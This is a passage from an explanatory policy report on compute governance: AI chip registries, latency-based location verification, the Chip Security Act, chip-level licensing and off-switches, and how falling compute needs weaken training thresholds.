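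A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could break the licensing rules in *A Narrow Path* or *Keep the Future Human*, but it would need years to complete a training run large enough for those schemes to ban. The same site could break the treaty's ban in three days, so satellite searches could help enforce the two schemes' bans much better than the treaty's.

### Does a gaming card count as an AI chip?

A registry also needs a rule for which chips to include. A rule based on performance is hard to evade by changing a product's name, but it can catch gaming cards. According to Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022, performs about 661 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore:

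661 × 8 ≈ 5,300

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a third of an H100's score, but that is above the main export threshold of 4,800. The October 2023 export rule exempted chips that weren't designed or marketed for data centres only if they scored below that threshold, so it covered the RTX 4090. Nvidia then released a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, that scored just under the threshold. The RTX 4090's successor, the RTX 5090, scores about 6,700. If the threshold stays the same, more gaming cards will cross it with each generation.

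Measured by total processing performance (TPP), 48 RTX 4090s match 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could stay undeclared under Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty. An internet café or animation studio could own that many 4090s. They would be much worse than the H100s for training a large model, because each has only 24 gigabytes of memory and they exchange data slowly. TPP doesn't account for either limitation.

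Shavit would instead exclude consumer cards, such as the RTX 4090, because checking them would mean monitoring people's personal computers, which he considers ethically unacceptable. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave consumer cards out of their analysis, and say researchers still need to find out whether people could use them to break an agreement. That depends partly on how well developers can train a model on scattered chips.

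The exclusion would keep the registry much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, in 2024. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of desktop graphics cards each year. Most are too slow to reach 4,800, and Nvidia doesn't publish separate sales figures for the few models that do. But a definition based only on marketing would let a company fill a building with fast gaming cards without registering any of them.

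A registry could combine the two approaches by including every chip above a performance threshold but exempting small purchases. A shop would record an order number when it sold a gaming card to an individual, and officials would look up the order only if the card was later found in a large cluster. A company that bought hundreds of cards, new or second-hand, would have to register them. Shops would need occasional audits, because one buyer could split a large order among many names. The exemption could also cover the few data-centre chips that individuals buy, since Shavit would leave those out too.

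## Can a chip's location be verified after it is sold?

A chip registry records where owners say their chips are. One way to check is to time a chip's response to a message sent over the internet. A fast response shows that the chip is near the server that sent the message, which can be enough to show that it isn't in China. A slow response proves very little, and a smuggler can disconnect the chip. But officials would at least learn which chips had stopped responding, and could investigate those first.

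### How a delay limits distance

Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, worked out the basic design for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They would put trusted servers, which they call landmarks, in data centres at known locations. A check would go like this:

1. The server sends the chip a random number (the challenge) and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result.
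3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip and not from another machine.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

Because the number is random, the owner can't prepare an answer in advance. The calculation in the last step is:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip delay ÷ 2

The formula divides by 2 because the signal has to go out and come back. Light travels at about 300,000 kilometres per second in a vacuum and 200,000 in optical fibre. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds (0.01 seconds), the limits are:

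- in a vacuum, 300,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km
- in fibre, 200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because the delay also includes the time to sign the reply and any network detours.

Brass and Aarne give the example of a Japanese company that buys a chip for a data centre in Tokyo. The nearest landmark is in Osaka, and a signal takes 4.665 milliseconds to travel one way between it and the chip. The chip must therefore be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. If the company had secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time would be about 24 milliseconds, and the chip could be anywhere within 4,848 km of Osaka. That area includes most of China as well as all of Japan, so officials would need to investigate.

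The slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Shanghai. An owner can't make a signal travel faster than light, but can make a nearby chip look distant by delaying its reply. Ordinary networks also add delays. Brass and Aarne report an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. Response times can therefore prove only that a chip is near a landmark server, so landmarks have to be in the countries where the chips are allowed to be. A server in Beijing couldn't show that a chip was outside China, however slowly the chip replied.

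Finding a chip's exact position is much harder than ruling out a country. Gill and colleagues (2010), whom Brass and Aarne cite, showed that an attacker who added delays could shift a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. A rule that rejects slow replies avoids this problem, because adding delay can only make a chip's reply more likely to be rejected.

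Distance from China makes verification easier in Southeast Asia, where the largest alleged smuggling cases took place. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. A landmark in Kuala Lumpur could confirm that a chip was outside China if it replied within 12 milliseconds, even assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Bangkok is only about 800 km from Yunnan, so the limit there is 5 milliseconds, which a chip in the same city should normally meet. The method is least useful near a restricted border. The Polish city of Gdansk is about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia, so a chip there would have to reply within about 1 millisecond.

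GPS is weak evidence of a chip's location because its signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre and are easy to fake. Brass and Aarne describe an attack that cost about $200. An internet address is also weak evidence, because an owner can route traffic through another country.

### The cost and the weaknesses

Brass and Aarne estimate that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They think a few dozen landmark servers would be enough for the whole world. Their very tentative figures are $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. At those prices, 36 servers would cost between $270,000 and $810,000 over three years, not including the cost of investigating suspicious results. Nvidia and AMD could probably add the signing function to existing chips through a firmware update, since the chips already contain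 security modules.

There could be many false alarms, because an honest chip fails the test whenever its connection is too slow. Brass and Aarne say that using the vacuum speed is safest against cheating but causes the most false alarms, perhaps in more than half of cases. In their example, the one-way time between a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka is 4.665 milliseconds. At the vacuum speed, the chip could be up to about 1,400 km from Osaka, and Shanghai is within that distance. The chip would therefore come under suspicion even if it had never left Tokyo, unless there was also a landmark in Tokyo. Using the fibre speed gives fewer false alarms, but a sophisticated smuggler could beat the test with a radio or laser link. The exercises in *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also produced frequent false alarms.

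A smuggler could also lease "dark fibre", spare optical cable that avoids the queues and detours of the public internet. Brass and Aarne estimate that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Signals on a private line can't travel faster than light in glass, so the line helps a smuggler most if officials have set a tighter limit based on normal internet delays.

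The secret key may be a more serious weakness. If a smuggler copied it, a cheap computer in Malaysia could respond in place of a chip that was really in China. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that people with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose recognising each GPU by its hardware's distinctive characteristics instead. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

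Brass and Aarne don't expect their system to stop a government that is willing to spend heavily and doesn't mind being caught. They think it would probably deter front companies, which would have to keep every false location plausible. The system would also give officials a reason to visit a site when its chips stopped responding. But it can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent a server in Malaysia, and the server would pass every location check.

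There is still little evidence from working systems. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, says developers have demonstrated delay-based verification on H100s. Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. That suggests tracking can work across many data centres, but Alphabet is tracking its own chips and so has no reason to cheat. There is no known large public trial in which the chips' owners tried to cheat.

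### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, are the lead sponsors of the Chip Security Act, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that eight House members from both parties introduced the House version on 15 May 2025. The bill later had 9 sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. GeoComply sells location-checking technology, so it could profit from the bill.

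Congress has since loosened the requirement. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) extended that to a year. By June 2026, the main requirement in the text proposed for the defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) no longer specified a location check, only a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

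That mechanism could take three main forms, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

| Option | What it can show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the site | Which chips were there on the day | The owner moves or substitutes chips between visits |
| Statement by the company | Where the company says the chips are | The company lies or has been deceived |
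| Location signal from the chip | That the chip was near a certain server when it replied | The chip doesn't reply, or another machine replies with its key |

According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would decide which to require and could require only one. This choice may matter more than anything else in the bill. If the department accepted company statements alone, little would change, because sellers already collect certificates from buyers, and the Super Micro case suggests that buyers can easily fake them.

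Inspections are stronger evidence, but only if the owner can't prepare for them. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, points out that the committee's March 2026 text calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones. An owner who knew the date could move equipment before the inspectors arrived. Inspectors also need to see everything on site. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after inspections left it with the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

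The requirement covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it might not apply to a chip sold to an American dealer. That would be a large gap if Nanos and colleagues are right that more of China's smuggled chips come through the United States than through any other country. A location check in the firmware of every chip would close this gap, but inspections of foreign data centres would not.

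The bill is narrower than some of its critics suggest. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says a draft excluded consumer hardware and prohibited any feature that could disable a chip without due process. The draft left more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down remotely, to a later study.

In July Senate leaders planned to add the Chip Security Act and the two other chip bills to their defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The act was still not law on 5 December 2026, but Bloomberg had reported that negotiators could release the final defence bill within days, according to Faisal. If the president signs the act into law before the end of the year with the June deadline unchanged, the Commerce Department will have until late 2027 to impose the requirement.

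### Can the industry do it?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also want proof that the technology works "at a global deployment scale" before any law requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this demand a Catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the proof. It also says Nvidia has described software-based location checks as "technically feasible to develop".

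Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia had gone further in private. He said that when he discussed the technical details with its representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster, a former physicist who has designed computer chips, had said in 2025 that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

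The two sides are partly talking about different things. Foster is right that a company can time a reply from an H100, and the prototypes support him. The industry has a better case on reliability, because no public figures show how often chips that are where their owners say they are would fail the test across thousands of data centres, or how well the keys would resist attack. A trial in a few countries could provide the first figure fairly quickly, and experts hired to cheat the system could test the keys.

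Nvidia's actions have also weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia introduced the software in 2025 and says it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Bloomberg described the wider compliance plan as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*.

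Fleet Intelligence shows a company where its GPUs are, monitors their condition, and uses cryptography to check their integrity, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). An Nvidia official told Reuters in December 2025 that the software would estimate a chip's location from the time it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers, much as in Brass and Aarne's design. Customers can use the results to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where.

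The cryptographic check should make it harder to pass off dummy servers as real ones, because an empty box has no key to sign with. But the customer has to run the software. A dishonest owner could leave it off some machines or disconnect them, and a chip that went to China before anyone installed the software would never appear in the reports. The most useful information may therefore be which chips are missing. To identify them, Nvidia or BIS would have to compare the reports with a list of every chip the customer had bought, and then follow up on any that were missing.

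Coverage is also limited. The 100,000 GPUs are fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported, and equal to less than 4% of the Hopper chips Nvidia sold in 2024. The new requirement would apply to a Singapore cloud company like Megaspeed, but Nvidia did not extend it to American cloud companies or to foreign buyers that keep the chips for their own use.

Honest customers may adopt the software voluntarily if it helps them get chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American reseller with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rules were "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed background checks. But he said his company would use Fleet Intelligence if that helped it win approval. If enough companies do the same, officials could focus on the ones that refuse.

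### Security risks and China's suspicions

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that compulsory location features would give hackers new ways into American chips and the systems that depend on them. The risk is real, because any software that answers outside messages can contain flaws, but how serious it is depends on the design. A program that only signs a random number gives hackers little to attack and doesn't need access to the owner's data. A system that could also shut the chip down would be far more dangerous if hackers gained control of it.

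The Chinese government raised a similar worry on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, Nvidia's chip for China. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in advanced chips but published no evidence that the H20 had a backdoor.

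Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that building in backdoors or "kill switches" would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology. He was answering American supporters of such features as well as Beijing.

A server can time a chip's replies without reading its data or controlling it, so a location check is not a backdoor in that sense. But a Chinese buyer has some reason to suspect that other controls would be added. According to Reuters, Foster proposed a bill in 2025 that would cover both tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. Customers can inspect the code of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which is open source, but they can't easily inspect all of the chip's firmware.

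Beijing continued to object in July 2026, when senators moved to add the Chip Security Act and the other two bills to the defence bill. It denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The suspicion could also spread to buyers in countries that the United States wants to keep as customers. Some might then choose Huawei's chips, which an American tracking system wouldn't cover.

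## Can a chip enforce its own licence?

A location check reports where a chip is but leaves it running. Engineers have also designed chips that would stop or slow down sharply unless the owner kept renewing a licence from a regulator. A smuggled chip would become useless once its last licence ran out, even if officials never found it. No AI chip on sale is known to work this way. The simplest version would need only new firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip, but versions meant to resist tampering by a determined owner need new hardware.

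### Permits that run out

Offline licensing, the mechanism behind Al Ramiah and colleagues' pause button, comes from two reports published in 2024, one of them by Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, turned the idea into a detailed design. A licence would be a small file that names one chip, carries a number, and allows a certain count of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor's work). The regulator would sign the file with a secret key, and the chip would check the signature as follows:

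1. When the chip starts, it confirms that the manufacturer signed its firmware, so the owner can't load a version without the licence check.
2. It looks for a licence that names this chip, has the regulator's signature and has a higher number than any licence it has used before.
3. If it finds one, it records the number and adds the allowance to a counter. Otherwise it refuses to compute.
4. The counter falls with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

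Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 runs at a little under 2 billion cycles per second, so the licence would last about six days of continuous use. In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, an unlicensed chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping. A smuggler with 10,000 H100s would then have the equivalent of 100. Ansari also reports that RAND compares this approach with Intel On Demand, which charges customers to unlock features of a processor they already have.

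Petrie estimated that a basic version would take about three months to develop and a sturdier one about six. Based on Nvidia's public documents, the H100 appears to have the main features required already, because it checks its firmware's signature and can block a return to an older version.

The chip also has to keep a record of which licences it has used, in memory that the owner can't rewrite. Tiny fuses inside the chip would work, since a blown fuse can't be reset, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If it had 100, used one per licence and had to last five years, each licence would have to run for at least 18 days. The chip would also lose any unused allowance whenever it was switched off. Longer licences would use fewer fuses but give a thief more time to use the chip. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to request new permission each time it starts, which makes the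 system more complicated.

A single bad firmware release could undo the scheme, because any chip not updated to a later version could keep running the faulty one indefinitely. Nvidia made this kind of mistake in 2021, when it released a test driver that accidentally removed its limit on cryptocurrency mining from a gaming card.

### Thousands of small locks

Firmware licensing relies on a few components that a skilled attacker could target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block would do a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, until its allowance ran out.

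Every block would start with an allowance of zero when the chip was switched on. The block would generate a random number, which the owner would pass to the regulator. The regulator would sign that number and send it back as a licence. Because the licence works only for that number, the block wouldn't need to remember old ones. The owner would have to keep renewing the licence because a regulator can't reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is hidden and offline.

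Attackers usually have the advantage in computer security because they need to succeed only once. Here the attacker is the chip's owner, who would have to defeat most of the blocks on the chip while keeping them working, and then repeat this for each additional chip.

Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, mainly to check signatures. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the cost is:

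10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors would be barely enough for each block once designers add protection against deliberately induced errors. But even if each block were ten times larger, 1,000 of them would fit in the same 0.5%, so space on the chip is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Engineering and trust are harder problems. A flaw in the blocks could disable chips that have valid licences, and leading chip designers would have to do much of the work. Owners of highly secure data centres may also object to sending data out for each renewal. Petrie estimates the amount at about 10 kilobytes, though 10,000 blocks each sending a 128-bit number would produce 160 kilobytes per chip.

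Petrie suggests putting several kinds of block on each chip, in case someone breaks the mathematics behind one kind of signature. Some would use methods that resist quantum computers. Others would compare parts of a long secret that the regulator also holds, which requires no cryptography.

### A supervisor beside the chip

An off-switch can stop a chip from running but can't control what it runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, proposes a more ambitious system called FlexHEG. FlexHEG would seal the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would have access to all the data and instructions going in and out.

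Guarantee processors on many chips could combine their records and certify that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure. They could also halt a large run unless the developer had a licence for it, and encrypt the finished weights so that only approved chips could run the model. Most controls on compute stop working once training is over, but this encryption would extend control to inference as long as the weights never left the sealed system.

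The rules would be in software, so whoever held the signing keys could update them without replacing the hardware. The chip might stop working unless it installed an update every three months. A government could instead use the same hardware only to verify developers' claims, with no power to stop a run.

If sensors detected someone opening the enclosure, the system would erase the secret keys that let the chip sign its reports. It could also blow fuses to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

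Even a perfect guarantee processor couldn't detect how people use a chip's output. A program that searches for security flaws does the same calculations whether its user plans to repair them or exploit them. Ansari adds that one guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of blocks but creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the processor would slow the AI chip by handling all the chip's traffic.

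Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, though they expect strong physical security to take several years. An early version might use the network card to supervise a whole server, protected by locks, seals and cameras. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe FlexHEG as still conceptual and would pursue offline licensing at the same time.

Some of the parts have uses outside regulation. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a project led by Northrop Grumman to connect an Nvidia GPU to a security module. The module would check that its surroundings are safe before letting the GPU process critical information. The project is meant to protect the owner's data from outsiders, which is easier than restraining an owner who can take the hardware apart.

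### Limits on joining chips together

Training a frontier model needs thousands of chips that exchange data quickly, so a regulator could restrict the links between chips. Under RAND's "fixed set" proposal, the manufacturer would group chips into pods that communicate at full speed internally but only slowly with anything outside. Ansari reports that an idea from a BIS request for comments would have capped the outside link at 1 gigabyte per second. An H100's link to its neighbours is 900 times as fast.

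*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip can connect to. Each chip would check the identity of other chips before exchanging data with them. A regulator could raise the cap for a licensed developer or lower it later. A cap would suit large clusters better than a fixed set of chips, because operators regularly have to replace chips that fail.

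Networking limits are in one way easier to get round than off-switches, because an owner has to unlock every chip that has an off-switch, while a few compromised chips might be enough to relay results between pods. New methods of training over slow connections also weaken any limit on bandwidth. Ansari therefore rates limits built into chips as speculative, and notes that nobody has calculated a bandwidth that would prevent frontier training but still allow other large scientific computing.

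### Checking a training run without seeing the model

Some licences would depend on how a developer trained a model or how it performed in tests. Developers won't want to show their weights and data to a regulator, let alone a foreign inspector. In theory, they could use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a claim without revealing the information behind it. But the Institute for Progress's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI and argues that verification should start in the hardware.

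A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that is meant to keep its contents secret even from the machine's owner. It can also produce a signed statement of which code it ran, called an attestation. A regulator's program could, for example, test a model inside the environment and report only whether the model passed. The H100 includes a trusted execution environment for cloud customers who don't want their provider to see their data.

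In 2025 Petrie and colleagues wrote that the GPU versions couldn't yet protect work spread across several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Ansari still considered this the central limitation in April 2026, because a frontier run uses hundreds or thousands of chips. Security is also a concern, because researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an older trusted environment, and the makers of such systems generally don't promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

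Shavit would check training runs afterwards, using evidence that the chips had saved along the way:

1. At random moments, the firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The owner keeps the copy. The chip keeps a hash, a short code calculated from the copy that would change if anyone altered it.
2. The developer keeps a "training transcript" containing the data, the settings and a series of saved versions of the model. The inspectors receive only hashes of these.
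3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read the hashes stored on them. For each one, the developer must identify the transcript of the run that produced those weights.
4. The developer loads the full transcript onto a neutral cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster repeats a few short stretches of training and checks that the results roughly match the saved versions.
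5. If they match, the cluster checks the transcript against the rules, such as a limit on total compute or a ban on certain data.

The random timing matters because a developer who knew when the next copy was due could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, so a chip that worked on a run for 30 days would have a 95% chance of holding at least one copy from it. For a company with 100,000 H100s, he calculates that a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end would require the following numbers of inspections.

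| Limit on training | Chips to inspect each year |
|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips or use them for longer. The figures apply to runs that use at least twice the permitted compute. A copy of the model saved before a run reached the limit does not prove a violation, since the developer might have stopped training there.

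The scheme's main weakness is in the fourth step, because nobody has a proven way to tell a real transcript from a fake. Shavit adapted the idea from "proof of learning", a method for showing who trained a model, and researchers later found ways to fool the original version. The problem is harder here because a developer hiding a forbidden run knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on the fake than on the run. Even an honest repeat of the training never matches exactly, because of small hardware differences. Inspectors would have one advantage, since the developer must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests they will use.

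*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic and concludes that countries could verify AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes would combine specialised checking hardware with a data centre that both sides had verified, much like Shavit's neutral cluster. Countries would have to build that facility and agree on its equipment before they could start checking.

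### How ready the technology is

Ansari's assessment of 20 mechanisms is useful because policy papers often discuss products and rough ideas as if they were equally available. Ansari reviewed research published from 2022 to 2026 and rated seven ways of monitoring compute, six ways of verifying claims and seven ways of enforcing rules. The ratings have four levels, adapted from the technology readiness scale that engineers use to describe how far an invention has progressed. Some mechanisms appear at more than one level because a simple version is closer to use than a secure one.

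| Level | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, site inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, software location checks, know-your-customer rules |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Secure FLOP counters, Shavit's transcripts, FlexHEG, embedded off-switches |
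| Speculative | Only a concept | Networking limits inside chips, joint control of training runs by several parties |

Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least mature. A domestic regulator can demand billing records and punish a company that falsifies them, but rival governments need evidence that doesn't depend on trusting each other's companies. Most of the proposed ways to get that evidence were still at the third level in April 2026.

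Ansari based the ratings on published papers and personal judgement, not laboratory tests, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. The ratings are still broadly consistent with *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), which lists tamper-resistant hardware, checks on what chips are computing and enforcement of compute limits among the unsolved problems. Petrie's one-year estimate for firmware licensing doesn't contradict Ansari's ratings, because Petrie accepts that the firmware version would be vulnerable to physical attacks.

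Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure mechanisms inside the chip, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. If the companies began in January 2027, the chips would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari warns that other countries could have their own advanced chip factories by then, which would leave the countries that now dominate manufacturing unable to insist on these mechanisms.

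### A company, a criminal group and a state

How strong a lock has to be depends on who owns the chip. A company trying to avoid fees or reports would probably start with software, for example by looking for flaws in the licence check or disguising its training as other work. Signed firmware already blocks the simplest methods. Ansari reports that programs monitoring power and network use identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the operators in that test weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested such programs against operators who are. A company with auditors, employees and assets to lose may still comply with its licence even if an expert could break the lock.

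A criminal group has less to lose and can work on the chips in private. Petrie designed the embedded off-switch mainly to stop a secret project with $1 billion to spend from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. At $40,000 each, 10,000 chips would cost $400 million, leaving the project up to $60,000 per chip to break the locks, before paying for buildings and electricity. A lock that cost only a few thousand dollars per chip to break would therefore not stop it.

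Ansari thinks a group like this could use commercially available tools to induce errors in the licence check, or to extract secret keys by measuring a chip's power use. Key extraction should be less of a problem for Petrie's main design, because its blocks contain only the regulator's public key. Inducing errors could still work, but the group would have to do it reliably in thousands of separate circuits on every chip.

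A state with specialised laboratories could take chips apart and alter individual circuits. Ansari considers this implausible for thousands of chips, even for a government, and worries more that a state could plant a hidden weakness in every chip by tampering with the design or the manufacturing. Petrie proposes auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to check that they match it. It would be simpler for a state with its own advanced factories to make chips without guarantee processors, and Petrie and colleagues admit that any such state could gradually leave an agreement this way.

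### Why traces may be enough

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that no technically viable attack, however sophisticated, could bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip. To meet this standard, designers would have to anticipate every method available to an owner with unlimited time and access. Shavit points out that hardware security specialists generally think such an owner can defeat a chip's protections.

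Making tampering detectable is easier than preventing it. Most physical attacks damage the chip or its packaging in ways that are almost impossible to hide from a later inspection. Inspectors don't have to find every altered chip, since one from a large run can be enough to expose the run. Ansari therefore recommends the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which relies on a good chance of detecting cheating rather than on making it physically impossible.

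Tamper-evident seals work only if inspectors can examine the chips and a government will act on what they find. A domestic licensing authority or a treaty body with inspection rights could meet both conditions. Officials trying to stop smuggling usually can't, because the chips are in a country that won't let them inspect. The lock on a smuggled chip therefore has to withstand tampering.

### Chips already in use

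Owners can install new firmware on an existing chip but can't add security blocks or a guarantee processor to it. Petrie suggests that governments require the update by law or, where they can't, make it a condition of buying more chips. Manufacturers could also make it a condition of the warranty. The chip could then send a signed report that it had installed the new version and could no longer run the old one. These incentives would work on a cloud company that buys chips every year, but someone with smuggled chips could ignore them and keep using the old firmware.

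The number of chips without secure locks would also grow while companies developed chips that had them. If the world's stock continued to double every seven months, it would rise about sixfold in 18 months, from 40 million to roughly 240 million H100-equivalents, before the first locked chip went on sale. This gap, like the one left by a registry that covered only new chips, would matter less for rules on the largest clusters than for a treaty like Scher and colleagues'.

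Governments could monitor many of the older chips without changing them. Petrie and colleagues recommend research on seals and camera systems that would reveal tampering with equipment already in data centres. Inspectors could use these only at sites they knew about.

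## Will control of chips still matter as AI methods change?

Registries, locks and inspections all rest on the assumption that building dangerous AI takes thousands of specialised chips. Four trends could undermine it. Training is becoming more efficient, developers can spread it over many sites, more of the computing happens after the main training run, and China is making more of its own chips. Because of the efficiency gains and the later computing, a fixed limit on training compute is already a poor guide to what a model can do. But building the most capable models still takes a very large number of chips.

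### Less compute for the same result

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, because they find better algorithms and prepare better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article by Anson Ho, gives a best guess that the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", partly because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used.

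Other estimates differ widely. An older figure of three times a year comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, and covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. MIRI, the institute that proposed the treaty, estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates only about 1.6 times a year, but it holds the data and model size fixed, which leaves out some of the main ways of saving compute.

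These rates determine how long a threshold keeps its meaning. The time before a capability slips below the line is:

years = log(compute needed now ÷ threshold) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

Suppose a worrying capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training today and the threshold is 10^25. At Ho's rate, the compute needed falls tenfold each year, so a developer could reach that capability without crossing the threshold in one year. The last column of the table shows when 16 H100s, running at 40% of their rated speed, could train a model with that capability within a year. That is the largest cluster that could stay undeclared under Scher and colleagues' treaty.

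| Yearly improvement | Source | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Time until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach | 4.9 years | 13 years |
| 3 times | Older estimate | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 1 year | 2.7 years |
| 60 times | MIRI (top of range) | 7 months | 18 months |

The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP became law in August 2024. At Ho's best-guess rate of progress, matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train then would take about 5 × 10^22 by December 2026, which 16 H100s could do in about 12 weeks. At the slow end of his interval it would take 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the threshold, and at the fast end about 10^21.

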